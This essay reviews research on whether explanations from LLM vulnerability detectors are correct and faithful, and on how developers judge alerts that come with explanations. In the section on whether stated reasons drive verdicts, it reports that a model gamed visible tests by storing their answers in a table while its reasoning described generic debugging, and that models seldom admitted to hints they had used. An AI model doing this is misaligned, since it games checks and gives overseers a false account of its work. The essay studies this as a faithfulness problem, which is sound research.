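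Some tools use one system to raise an alert and another to explain it. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o explain alerts from Semgrep, a rule-based code checker. GPT-4o could describe the code, but it had played no part in Semgrep's decision. The researchers noticed that GPT-4o's explanations implied a vulnerability even when the alert was false.

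### Correct reasons and faithful reasons

An explanation is correct if what it states about the code is true, and faithful if it gives the reason for the model's verdict. Suppose a model flags `save_name`, with its unsafe `strcpy` and harmless `memcpy`:

| Written explanation | Alert depended on `strcpy` | Alert depended on `memcpy` |
|---|---|---|
| "`strcpy` can overflow `buf`" | Correct and faithful | Correct but unfaithful |
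| "`memcpy` can overflow the record" | Neither | Faithful but incorrect |

To repair this function, a developer needs only a correct explanation, which they can check by reading the code. If they want to predict what the model will do with other functions, it also matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the model made its prediction, and they can't check that by reading the code.

Research on vulnerability explanations often uses "faithful" to mean correct. Johnson and colleagues asked four security trainers to rate how faithful GPT-4o's explanations were, defining the word as free of hallucination. In *VULREAD*, Mukhtar, Yao and colleagues (2026) train models to write explanations that fit the right category of weakness, and describe this as encouraging faithful reasoning. In one of their examples, an existing model correctly flags a function with a memory leak but describes the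 leak as a different kind of bug. Training on the right categories could fix that mistake without making the explanation a more accurate account of how the model reached its prediction.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong cause

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with an incorrect explanation in *Beyond True or False*. They collected 4,998 vulnerabilities of 149 types from three datasets, including PrimeVul, and added related code such as callers and type definitions. GPT-5 wrote a reference account of each root cause, based on the fix, the official description and the developers' discussions. Two of the researchers worked out 100 of the causes without seeing GPT-5's accounts, and their findings matched its accounts every time.

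The test used 114 vulnerabilities whose causes people had checked, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The ten models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model judged every function twice, once with a hint about the type of weakness and once without. GPT-5 then compared the cause each model gave with the reference cause.

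Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with hallucinated or causally wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% without the hint and 26.1% with it. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function in which a `strncpy` reads past the end of its source, but its explanation attributed the problem to a later `sprintf` and described the `strncpy` as "good practice." A developer who followed this explanation would rewrite the wrong line and leave the bug in place.

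GPT-5's grading was fairly reliable. The researchers checked 400 of its judgments and found that 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were wrong. If those rates held for the correct verdicts, the corrected figure would be about 29%.

However, the models were barely better than chance at detecting vulnerabilities. Half the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, and the models were right in 2,394 of 4,560 cases (52.5%). Many of their correct verdicts were therefore probably lucky, and a lucky verdict will often come with a wrong reason. A more accurate detector should have a lower share of wrong explanations, even if it is no better at explaining itself.

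The 30.3% also includes repaired functions that the models correctly called safe, so it doesn't tell a developer how often a correct alert comes with a wrong explanation. That share could be much higher. Without the hint, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct alerts had the wrong explanation.

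From the 400 checked explanations, Lu and colleagues also identified twelve ways in which the reasoning fails:

| Kind of failure | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Focus | Examining the wrong part of the code |
| Understanding the code | Misreading data flow, control flow, the logic within a function, or behaviour across functions |
| Logic | Ignoring counter-evidence, mistaking a superficial feature for the cause, starting from a false assumption, or self-contradiction |
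| Generated text | Inventing facts about the code, exaggerating weak clues, or padding |

Failures of understanding and logic were the most common in every model. All twelve types of failure concern correctness. If a model flagged `save_name` because of the `memcpy` and said so in its explanation, the explanation would be faithful. Lu and colleagues would still count it as a failure, because the model mistook a superficial feature for the cause.

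Models also gave correct explanations less often when the code was rewritten. The researchers rewrote 100 small test programs without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. They scored each model with a reasoning F-measure, which counts an alert on vulnerable code as correct only if the model also gives the right cause. Without the hint, the average score fell from 53% to 27%. Part of the drop may come from another change. The researchers also removed comments and function names that gave away the answer, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the original programs still had them.

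Training a detector on written reasoning may make its performance more stable when code is changed. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that F-measures mostly fell by no more than 1.12 percentage points for models trained to reason explicitly, and that models trained without explicit reasoning were less stable.

### Training a model to connect its steps

Lu and colleagues' remedy, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its explanation as a directed acyclic graph, in which each step cites the earlier steps it depends on. For `save_name`, the graph might be:

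1. `buf` has room for 16 bytes (fact from line 2).
2. `strcpy` copies without checking the length (fact from line 3).
3. A name of 16 or more characters overflows `buf` (from steps 1 and 2).
4. The function is vulnerable (from step 3).

A model first learns this format from 8,157 examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for connecting every line of reasoning to a conclusion and for reaching a conclusion that matches the reference.

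On 114 functions from another dataset, DAGVUL raised the reasoning F-measure of the language model Qwen3-8B from 54% with a plain prompt to 71%. The same kind of reinforcement learning on ordinary written reasoning reached only 58%, so the graph structure seems to have helped. Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 13.3% over their baselines. The improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms. DAGVUL gave the right cause for 33 of the 57 vulnerable functions, fewer than the 49 that ordinary fine-tuning on written explanations got right.

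With a hint about the weakness type, a DAGVUL-trained Llama model scored 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both gave the right cause for 43 of the 57 functions, and the Llama model scored higher only because it raised nine false alarms, while Claude raised thirteen. Without the hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than either DAGVUL model. The coding agents Claude Code (78%) and Codex (81%), which can look up related code, did better still.

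DAGVUL's rewards depend on the explanation's structure and whether its conclusion is correct, not on whether the model used the steps to reach that conclusion. A model could predict "vulnerable" because of the `memcpy`, write the four steps above to support that prediction, and receive the full reward.

### Checking each step against the code

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) check explanations without a reference answer. They first read free-text explanations from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The vulnerable versions had a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The models named this weakness for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions. Between 19% and 34% of the explanations relied on claims that could not be confirmed from the code shown.

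Claude Sonnet 5 also cited outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The abstract states that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results don't support that figure.

A simplified version of Hu and colleagues' main example shows why such mistakes are easy to miss:

```c
1  entry *e = lookup(cache, key);
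2  if (e == NULL) return;
3  cache_remove(cache, key);     /* removes entry */
4  e->refs--;
5  if (e->refs == 0) {
6      free(e->name);
7      free(e);
8      log_eviction(key, e->name);
9  }
```

The bug is on line 8, which reads `e->name` after lines 6 and 7 have released the memory. The comment on line 3 is out of date, because `cache_remove` only takes the key out of an index. The model correctly reported a use-after-free but explained that line 3 had freed the entry, which would put the bug on line 4. A second language model, acting as a judge, relied on the same comment and accepted the explanation. Judges can also make up reasons. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studied models that judge summaries and found that they often rationalized when researchers changed the labels shown to the judges.

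Hu and colleagues' system, VERA, makes the detector fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. The record lists the relevant pointers and operations, traces each piece of memory through the states "null," "allocated" and "freed," states which rules the code breaks, and gives a verdict. VERA then looks for eight kinds of error:

- missing or invented variables and operations
- unsupported assumptions
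- wrong state changes
- mistakes about pointers that share memory
- gaps in the trace
- invented execution paths
- reliance on code that never runs
- a verdict that contradicts the trace

In the example, VERA finds that the record leaves out the two calls to `free` and the later use of `e->name`, and that nothing in the code supports the claim about `cache_remove`.

Most of the checks use fixed rules and a parser, so an explanation's fluent wording doesn't affect their results. The checks for unsupported assumptions and shared memory depend on a language model and are less reliable. When the researchers planted errors in records, the check for assumptions caught only 20% to 47% of them with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

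The researchers then audited records from six models. The table gives the share of records that failed each check, leaving out the two checks that depend on a language model and the one for code that never runs, which almost no record failed:

| Check | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Execution paths | 23% | 22% |
| Complete trace | 31% | 31% |
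| State changes | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict agrees with trace | 64% | 59% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that correct verdicts don't guarantee correct reasoning. That seems right, but the table also shows that developers can't use VERA's checks to decide which verdicts to believe, because an alert that fails the checks is about as likely to be correct as one that passes. Some failures may just be omissions from the form that didn't affect the verdict.

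It's also unclear how many of the failures are real. The researchers measured false positives on records that VERA had mostly passed as clean before they planted errors, so the low rates they found may not hold for ordinary records. When GPT-4.1 listed errors in 3,000 records without knowing VERA's categories, it reported about 150 contradictions between a verdict and its supporting analysis, which is at most 5% of records. VERA found such contradictions in about 60%. GPT-4.1 probably misses many, but that may not explain such a large gap. The claim that VERA exposes 87% of the errors missed by a free-text judge is also uncertain, because it counts every VERA flag as a real error.

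VERA doesn't test faithfulness directly, but a verdict that contradicts the written steps is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. In one record for a Linux function, Claude Sonnet 5 set a pointer to null, used it in the next step, and then stated that the function had no null-pointer error. That conclusion didn't follow from the written steps. A consistent record doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because the model may have written it to fit a verdict it reached on other grounds.

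### Why did another study find nearly perfect explanations?

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues came to a much more favourable conclusion in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (April 2026). A practitioner graded 986 explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, and gave 928 of them (94%) full marks for correctness, which required the right type, location and root cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 got full marks for both correctness and completeness in 93.6% of its explanations.

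| | Lu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, free text | Lira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 114 vulnerable functions and their repairs | 64 use-after-free functions and their repairs | 251 vulnerable functions |
| Grading | GPT-5, with a human check | Two security experts | One practitioner |
| Result | Wrong reasoning for 30.3% of correct verdicts | Right weakness type for 3–16% of vulnerable functions | Right type, location and cause in 94% of explanations |

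Lira and colleagues tested better models than Lu and colleagues, whose ten included GPT-3.5 and several small models, and this can explain some of the contrast between their results. But Hu and colleagues tested newer and mostly larger models than Lira and colleagues did, so better models can't explain that contrast.

The code being tested matters more. Hu and colleagues' test was probably harder than average, because a use-after-free can be hard to recognise from one function when the memory may be released elsewhere. But Lira and colleagues drew their functions from ReposVul, one of Lu and colleagues' three sources, so those two studies used similar code.

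A bigger difference is that Lira and colleagues tested only vulnerable functions, so they couldn't measure false alarms, as they acknowledge. A model that flagged every function would have had perfect detection scores, and its explanations of false alarms would never have been graded. In Hu and colleagues' test, the models flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired version in 33% to 58% of pairs. Lira and colleagues also acknowledge that the vulnerabilities they used are public and may have been in the models' training data.

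The correctness scores also look too high. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged only 76% of the functions as vulnerable when it saw just their code, so a representative sample of 251 would include about 61 that it had called safe. An explanation of why vulnerable code is safe can't give the right cause, but only 22 of the 251 explanations lost marks for correctness. Either the sample contained too many functions that the model had flagged, or some of the marks were wrong.

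The 94% therefore suggests that inexpensive models can often describe a vulnerability in code known to contain one. A developer with an alert doesn't know whether the code is vulnerable. The figure would be more useful if the same experts graded explanations for both vulnerable and repaired functions without knowing which was which.

### Does a highlighted line improve the explanation?

A highlight and a written explanation can also be combined by giving a model a suspicious line and asking it to explain the problem. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) tested this with a chain of three models. A detector flags functions and predicts the type of weakness, and a second model writes out the suspicious line, as in LocVul. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small language model, then writes the explanation. This explanation can't show why the detector made its predictions, because Qwen receives only the code and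 sometimes the predicted line and type.

The detector, the first step in the chain, found under 5% of vulnerable functions in the main test. Learning the true weakness types helped it no more than learning randomly shuffled ones. On pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, it did no better than chance.

In 90.83% of cases, the second model's output didn't exactly match any line in the source. Most of these lines were probably close copies, because replacing each with the most similar real line put the labelled line first for 83.8% of functions. The 90.83% figure may include several generated lines per function. It can't be a simple share of functions, because exact matching alone found the labelled line for 41.6% of them.

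Le and Huynh then had Qwen explain 50 vulnerable functions under four conditions. Two raters scored the explanations from 1 to 5 without seeing which condition each came from:

| Information given to Qwen | Root cause | Support from evidence | Weakness type | Repair | Has unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function, predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 90% |
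| Function, predicted line and type | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 86% |
| Function, true line and type | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 87% |

Adding a predicted line raised the evidence score by more than a point but did not change the root cause score. The explanations pointed to specific code more convincingly, but they were no more correct about what was wrong with it. Adding the predicted type didn't improve anything.

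Even when Qwen was given the true line and weakness type, 87% of its explanations contained unsupported claims. Its score for the weakness type rose, as expected, since it had been given the answer. The small gain in the root-cause score was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen has only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably do better, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how well current tools perform.

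In a separate test on later code, the detector kept the alert threshold chosen on earlier code. It still ranked vulnerable functions above safe ones fairly often, but no vulnerable function reached the threshold in any of the five training runs. Recall was therefore zero, and no vulnerable function would have reached the stage that writes explanations. Accuracy was still 96.6% because only 3.4% of the functions were vulnerable.

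Much of the study can't be reproduced exactly. Le and Huynh report that they no longer have the list of samples used in the detection tests, the detector's predictions, the rankings of candidate lines, the final prompt for the explanations, the raters' instructions or the log of the explainer's memory use. The raters' scores are public, so other researchers can still recalculate the table above.

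### Do the stated reasons drive the verdict?

The studies above mostly test whether explanations are correct. One way to test whether they are faithful is to change something the explanation doesn't mention and see whether the verdict changes. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, using eight models and three programming languages. They kept the code the same and varied its stated author (a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer), the wording of the task, or the result of an earlier scan. Between the reassuring and alarming versions, the rates of correct and false alerts shifted by an average of 33.2% for the wording, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author.

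If changing only the author turns a "safe" verdict into "vulnerable," an explanation that mentions only the code omits something the verdict depended on. The explanation may still be partly faithful, because the model might need both a suspicious `strcpy` and a junior author to answer "vulnerable," like the toy AND detector. But Shahriar and colleagues found that models often switched to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual fault, so in those cases the new verdict didn't come from a better reading of the code. They used the explanations to see which fault the model reported rather than to test faithfulness, and their ten-word limit left little room to mention the author.

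Repaired functions offer a similar test. If a model's explanation cites the `strcpy` in `save_name`, but the model still flags the function after a sound repair, the `strcpy` wasn't necessary for the alert. Lu and colleagues found that every model reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. They don't report how often a model gave the right cause but still flagged the repaired function, which would be the most direct evidence of unfaithfulness in their data.

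Tests on other tasks give more reason to doubt written explanations. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models that had used a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. In programming tasks described in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model often passed the visible tests by storing their answers in a table, while its written reasoning described only generic debugging. Some training methods made the model mention the table more often but didn't necessarily stop the model from using it.

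Researchers can also alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *RFEval* (2026) did this by inserting flawed reasoning. In code generation, the most common failure was that the model's stated position changed but its answer didn't. This is evidence that, at least in those cases, the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that altering a step in an explanation can have a large effect on the model's answer simply because the step contains that answer. If an explanation ends with "so this function is vulnerable," changing that sentence to "so this function is safe" may flip the verdict even if the earlier text had no influence on it.

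None of these studies edits the reasoning behind a vulnerability verdict, but the test would be fairly simple for a model that writes its reasoning before its verdict. For `save_name`, a researcher could replace "the name may be longer than the array" with "callers limit the name to 15 characters," delete any later sentence that states or implies the verdict, and let the model continue. If the verdict changed, and equally large edits to irrelevant sentences had no effect, that would be good evidence that the model used the stated reason.

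## What do developers need before they act on an alert?

Before changing any code, a developer needs to know whether the fault is real in this program, whether an attacker can reach it, where to repair it and what the repair might break. Highlights and written explanations mostly describe the code at the alert, but the answers are often elsewhere. People usually say explanations help, but the few experiments that include false alerts have not found that explanations clearly improve people's decisions.

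### Seventeen developers on their own code

The most realistic test of a neural detector with developers used DeepVulGuard, a plugin for Visual Studio Code. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) asked 17 Microsoft developers to run it on projects they were working on or knew well. The developers scanned 24 projects with over 1.7 million lines of code, and the plugin produced 170 alerts and 50 suggested fixes. They were well qualified to judge the plugin, with a median of 11 years' experience, and 56% had expertise in building tools that check code without running it.

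DeepVulGuard combined two models, CodeBERT and GPT-4. CodeBERT, fine-tuned on 1.3 million alerts from the code checker CodeQL, predicted whether a piece of code was vulnerable, which tokens were at fault and which of 27 types of vulnerability was present. GPT-4 then received the code with a comment marking the suspicious line, and answered "Yes" or "No" with an explanation. The plugin showed the alert and the explanation only if GPT-4 answered "Yes."

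Nothing on the developer's screen explained CodeBERT's prediction. The highlights were further predictions from a model trained to locate faults. GPT-4 wrote the text without access to CodeBERT's computation, so it could not explain how CodeBERT reached its prediction. At best, the text explained why GPT-4 let the alert through.

On SVEN, a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, 80% of the plugin's alerts were correct. That just meets the limit found in an earlier survey, in which most developers tolerated up to 20% false alarms. On their own code, the developers gave detailed feedback on 51 alerts that had passed the GPT-4 filter:

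| Developers' verdict | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Useful | 18% |
| Wrong because of missing context | 51% |
| Wrong because of a misread pattern | 31% |

Without enough context, the plugin wrongly treated values as user-controlled or missed protections in the calling code or the runtime environment. In one C# function, it warned that a redirect could send people to a malicious website, but the developer knew that the address came from an internal database that attackers couldn't change. The plugin also misread patterns, for example by flagging harmless constant strings as passwords.

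The 18% isn't directly comparable with the 80%, because most participants worked in TypeScript or C#, which made up only 6% of the training data, and because an alert can be correct but useless. One participant agreed that an alert about an SSH key file described a vulnerability, but dismissed it because anyone who could read that file would have access to many other passwords anyway. Even so, these developers rejected about four in five of the alerts they discussed.

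On average, they rated the usefulness of the alerts at 2.5 out of 5 and the fixes at 2. About 30% said that frequent false alarms had made them lose trust in the plugin. Yet 53% said they trusted the alerts, and 59% would keep using the plugin. Some of those who said they trusted the alerts may have meant only that the alerts were worth checking. If they meant that they believed the alerts, their trust was not calibrated, because calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely an alert is to be right.

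### Wordy explanations, partial highlights and unclear scores

Steenhoek and colleagues also sorted the comments that participants made about each feature as they worked:

| Feature | Positive comments | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 35% | Too wordy (42%), too general (11%), inconsistent with the fix (11%) |
| Highlights | 21% | Incomplete (58%), at the point of failure instead of the root cause (21%) |
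| Confidence scores | 50% | Unclear meaning (39%), high score on a false alert (11%) |
| Suggested fixes | 44% | Missing context (39%), too complex (9%), only a placeholder (9%) |

These figures are shares of comments, not people, and the totals may be small. The figures for highlights are consistent with a total of only 19 comments, and those for confidence scores with only 18.

One developer usually read only a line or two of an explanation and preferred to look at the fix to find out what the problem was. Others agreed, and 14% of the comments on fixes mentioned that comparing the bad code with the good code made the root cause clearer. A short diff may therefore explain a fault better than a paragraph, provided the two agree. In one case, the explanation warned against using the function `btoa`, but the suggested fix used it.

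The incomplete highlights that developers complained about are partly a display problem. CodeBERT marked individual tokens, so an underline could start in the middle of a word. One participant thought this meant the plugin might have marked the wrong line. Token-level explainers have the same problem. Highlighting whole lines or complete expressions would avoid it without changing the model.

The wish to see the root cause is harder to satisfy. When a program used a file path without checking it, the plugin marked the place where the path caused damage. One participant would have preferred to add the check much earlier, where the program downloads or extracts the file, so that all later code could rely on it.

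Participants mostly used the confidence score to decide which alerts to read first. But the score measures the model's confidence in its prediction, not how much harm the fault could do. If an alert about a password for a test database scores 0.95 and one about a flaw that would let a stranger run commands on the server scores 0.60, a developer who sorts by confidence will read the less serious alert first. Steenhoek and colleagues suggest combining the score with a measure of severity.

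Developers also lost some trust in the plugin when a false alert had a high score. One such alert is weak evidence against the scores, because even if they were perfectly calibrated, about one in twenty alerts with a score of 0.95 would be false.

### Four questions about an alert

The rejected alerts and the complaints point to four questions that a developer has to answer. For `save_name`, the function that copies a user's name into a 16-byte array, they look like this:

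| Question | What would answer it | What a highlight on line 3 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fault real here? | The size of `buf` and the longest name the callers allow | A place to start reading |
| Can an attacker reach it? | A path from outside input to `name` | Nothing, because the path starts outside the function |
| Where should the repair go? | The other functions that handle the same name | One candidate, the point of failure |
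| What would the repair break? | The code that depends on `save_name`, and its tests | Nothing |

Developers also need to know whether a fix will cause other problems, which is easy to overlook. Copying only the first 15 characters of a name prevents the overflow, but it silently shortens long names, so two users could end up with the same one. A length check that returns early leaves the old name in the record. Two of the 24 DeepVulGuard fixes that participants discussed solved the security problem but broke something else. One developer agreed with the proposed change to a function, but would have had to find every place that used the function and change those too.

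The verdicts on DeepVulGuard's alerts suggest roughly how often a highlighted line would help developers judge an alert. For the 31% that misidentified a pattern, the line should often be enough, since a developer can see that a constant string isn't a password. For the 51% that lacked context, the deciding fact was elsewhere in the program, in its environment or in the developer's own knowledge, so an accurate highlight would make those alerts quicker to find but no easier to judge.

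Other developers ask for similar evidence. *Investigating Developer-Reported Software Security Testing Challenges* (2026) found that developers most often discussed problems with interpreting alerts and judging their reliability, and that such problems were becoming more common. The paper recommends explanations that show which code or dependency path led to the alert and whether an attacker could exploit it in that application.

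A data-flow trace comes closer to this than a highlight does, because it follows a value from where it enters the program to where it does harm. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*, Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) showed 19 practitioners and researchers an early version of SAFE, a plugin that uses a language model to explain alerts from rule-based checkers. Participants described the step-by-step view of the data flow as the plugin's best feature. They also wanted to know how serious each fault was and how long a fix would take. The most experienced survey respondent said that people facing a thousand alerts often lack the motivation to open the first one.

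A trace needs a checker that analyses how data moves between functions. The typical neural detector reads one function and can't supply it.

### Do people feel helped?

Most studies of explanations for code ask people whether the explanations were useful. In *A user-centred evaluation of DisCERN*, Wijekoon and Wiratunga (2023) asked this about two kinds of explanation. One group saw tokens coloured by their LIME scores. The other saw counterfactuals from DisCERN, with the original and changed code side by side. DisCERN finds the most similar safe function in the training data and, guided by the tokens with the highest attribution, copies statements from it into the flagged function until the detector's prediction changes.

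The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the answers of 78 people in the DisCERN group and 68 in the LIME group. Each person judged three Java functions, all with the same kind of arithmetic error. Participants said the explanation helped detect the vulnerability in 67% of responses in the DisCERN group and 63% in the LIME group. That difference is smaller than its standard error, even if we treat every response as independent.

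After seeing a counterfactual, participants named more of the lines that needed changing. This is weak evidence that they understood the fault, because the display had just shown them those lines. People who had already judged the code to be vulnerable were also much more likely to call the explanation helpful (for counterfactuals, 84% did, compared with 54% of everyone else). The explanations may have helped people who knew more, or people may have liked them for confirming what they already thought. The second possibility is also a concern with the Facebook study of counterfactuals.

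The main limitation is that all three functions were vulnerable. Someone who believed every explanation would have been right every time, so the study can't show whether either kind of explanation helps people reject a false alert.

Several other studies have the same gap. Steenhoek and colleagues describe an experiment with AIBugHunter, a tool that locates, classifies and repairs vulnerabilities. With the tool, six developers needed 3 to 4 minutes to diagnose and fix a vulnerability, instead of 10 to 15. But the experiment used a single bug, so it doesn't show what happens when the tool is wrong.

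*Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) included wrong highlights in a study with ten participants, comparing correct locations from its own tool, WAVES, with incorrect ones from LineVul. This comparison can show that a correct location is more helpful than a wrong one, but a developer with a new alert doesn't know whether the highlighted location is correct.

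*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2023) mentions a study by Jiarpakdee and colleagues of how useful three explanation tools are for defect prediction. That study surveyed practitioners' opinions, so it too is evidence about perceived usefulness.

The largest recent survey covers smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) surveyed 150 developers, auditors and other practitioners. Only 35% said they never ignore an alert. The main reasons for ignoring one were too many false alarms (33%) and unclear explanations (19%). Respondents wanted explanations to include a brief description (82%), a suggested fix (82%) and the exact location of the bug (78%).

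Nearly all the developers (98.67%) said they would be more confident that an alert was real if it came with an explanation. Half raised their confidence by at least two points on a five-point scale. This is worrying, because the question didn't specify whether the explanation was any good. If a tool attaches an explanation to every alert, true or false, having one is no evidence that the alert is real. The explanation's content has to distinguish true alerts from false ones, and developers have to notice the difference.

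Speed is a similarly incomplete measure. The industrial study *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that explanations from language models cut the time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to 3. It also reported that the explanations helped people find the issue faster even when they contained inaccuracies. But a reviewer who accepts the model's verdict without checking will also be fast. The best method in that study was 93% to 94% accurate, so a reviewer who copied its verdicts would usually have been right, with or without the explanation.

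In *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), 12 professional developers spent 29 seconds on each alert with the new system, down from 42, and their trust rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. Some of that trust was probably justified, because the system's filter for false alerts halved its false-positive rate. However, the paper reports only time, trust and perceived noise, not how often the developers' decisions were correct.

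*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) proposes an experiment that would measure these outcomes separately. Developers would patch vulnerabilities using either a language model or ordinary documentation, and the researchers would record how long they took, how secure the patches were and how helpful they found the model. The researchers hypothesize that developers using the model will work faster and find it helpful, but write less secure patches.

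### Experiments with false alerts

Sun and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments that include false alerts. Open-source projects often fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, and the researchers trained CodeBERT to recognise such fixes. A second CodeBERT-based model generated a description of the vulnerability. Ten students with some industry experience judged six code changes that the detector had flagged, of which four were security fixes and two were false alerts. Half of the students saw only the prediction, and the other half also saw the description.

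| | Prediction only | Prediction and description |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on true alerts | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Correct on false alerts | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average time on true alerts | 127 seconds | 106 seconds |
| Average time on false alerts | 139 seconds | 148 seconds |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the descriptions helped with true alerts but not with false ones, where they seemed to confuse people. That is plausible, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Students with the description did worse on one false alert and better on the other.

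The descriptions gave the students little useful information. Five of the six listed improper input validation as the cause, including one for a false alert. A reader couldn't have told from that phrase whether the alert was real, and had to go back to the code.

Johnson and colleagues ran two larger experiments. In the first, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots and judged whether reported vulnerabilities were real. Each person used both Qodana, an ordinary code checker, and a prototype with explanations from GPT-4. They preferred the prototype, rating its clarity at 4.45 out of 6 compared with 3.45 for Qodana. But they judged correctly about 41% of the time with the prototype and 40% with Qodana.

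The ten people who started with the prototype did better with both tools than the ten who started with Qodana. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the order of the tools. With ten people in each group, it is also quite possible that the first group happened to be more skilled.

The second experiment compared two versions of SAFE. The older one explains an alert with a single request to a language model. In the newer one, the model must look up the rule behind the alert and read the relevant project code before it writes anything. The display starts with a one-sentence summary and links the text to the data flow. Each of the 24 participants used both versions, on a total of ten alerts from a Java application, five true and five false.

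| Measure | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% |
| Correct fixes for real faults | 19% | 41% |
| Minutes per alert | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 |

Only the difference in usability was statistically significant, though the difference in fixes came close. Participants had 15 minutes for five alerts and typically reached two or three, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in verdicts. Still, someone who believed every alert would have been right about half the time, and participants didn't do clearly better than that with either version.

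Both groups had explanations, so the experiment didn't test whether having an explanation is better than having none. The results suggest that better explanations may help developers more with repairing a fault than with deciding whether it is real. This fits what participants said afterwards, that the data-flow steps made a fault easier to locate and understand. Two of them added that this didn't make the tool's assessment more believable.

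Their trust ratings rose by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, although Johnson and colleagues had expected the newer version to earn more trust. I think the flat rating counts in the newer version's favour, because more trust without more accurate verdicts would have been worse.

### Explanations that argue for the alert

The design of these tools makes developers more likely to over-rely on them by accepting wrong predictions. DeepVulGuard hides every alert that GPT-4 rejects, so every explanation a developer sees supports the alert. SAFE's explanations must include what an attacker would gain, an attack scenario and a fix. The format has no section for reasons to doubt the alert, and the model is not allowed to give its own verdict. In Johnson and colleagues' first experiment, the fixed format sometimes led GPT-4 to explain false alerts as real vulnerabilities.

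An experiment outside programming measured what such one-sided explanations do. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model. Half of the answers were wrong, and few participants could have solved the problems themselves. Each person saw one of five displays:

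| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

A supporting explanation made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Arguments for and against made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning text made just as many correct judgments. With 25 people per display, differences of five or six percentage points could also be due to chance.

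The paper measures "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47%, for people who saw no explanation. The supporting explanation lowered it to 44%. People who saw that explanation accepted more wrong answers, but their acceptance of right answers increased even more. So these results don't support the paper's statement that explanations increased false trust by this measure.

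How much this matters depends on how many alerts are false. Suppose 18 of 100 alerts are real, roughly the share that developers found useful in DeepVulGuard, and developers behave like Palod and colleagues' participants. Without explanations, they would accept about 11 real alerts and 44 false ones. With supporting explanations, they would accept about 14 real and 48 false, catching the most vulnerabilities but also wasting the most work. With arguments on both sides, they would accept about 12 real and 38 false.

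Real developers can read the code and run it, so they should do better than this. A two-sided explanation could also show them where to look. For `save_name`, it would mention the unchecked `strcpy` but also that the callers may already limit the length of names, so the developer would know to check the callers next.

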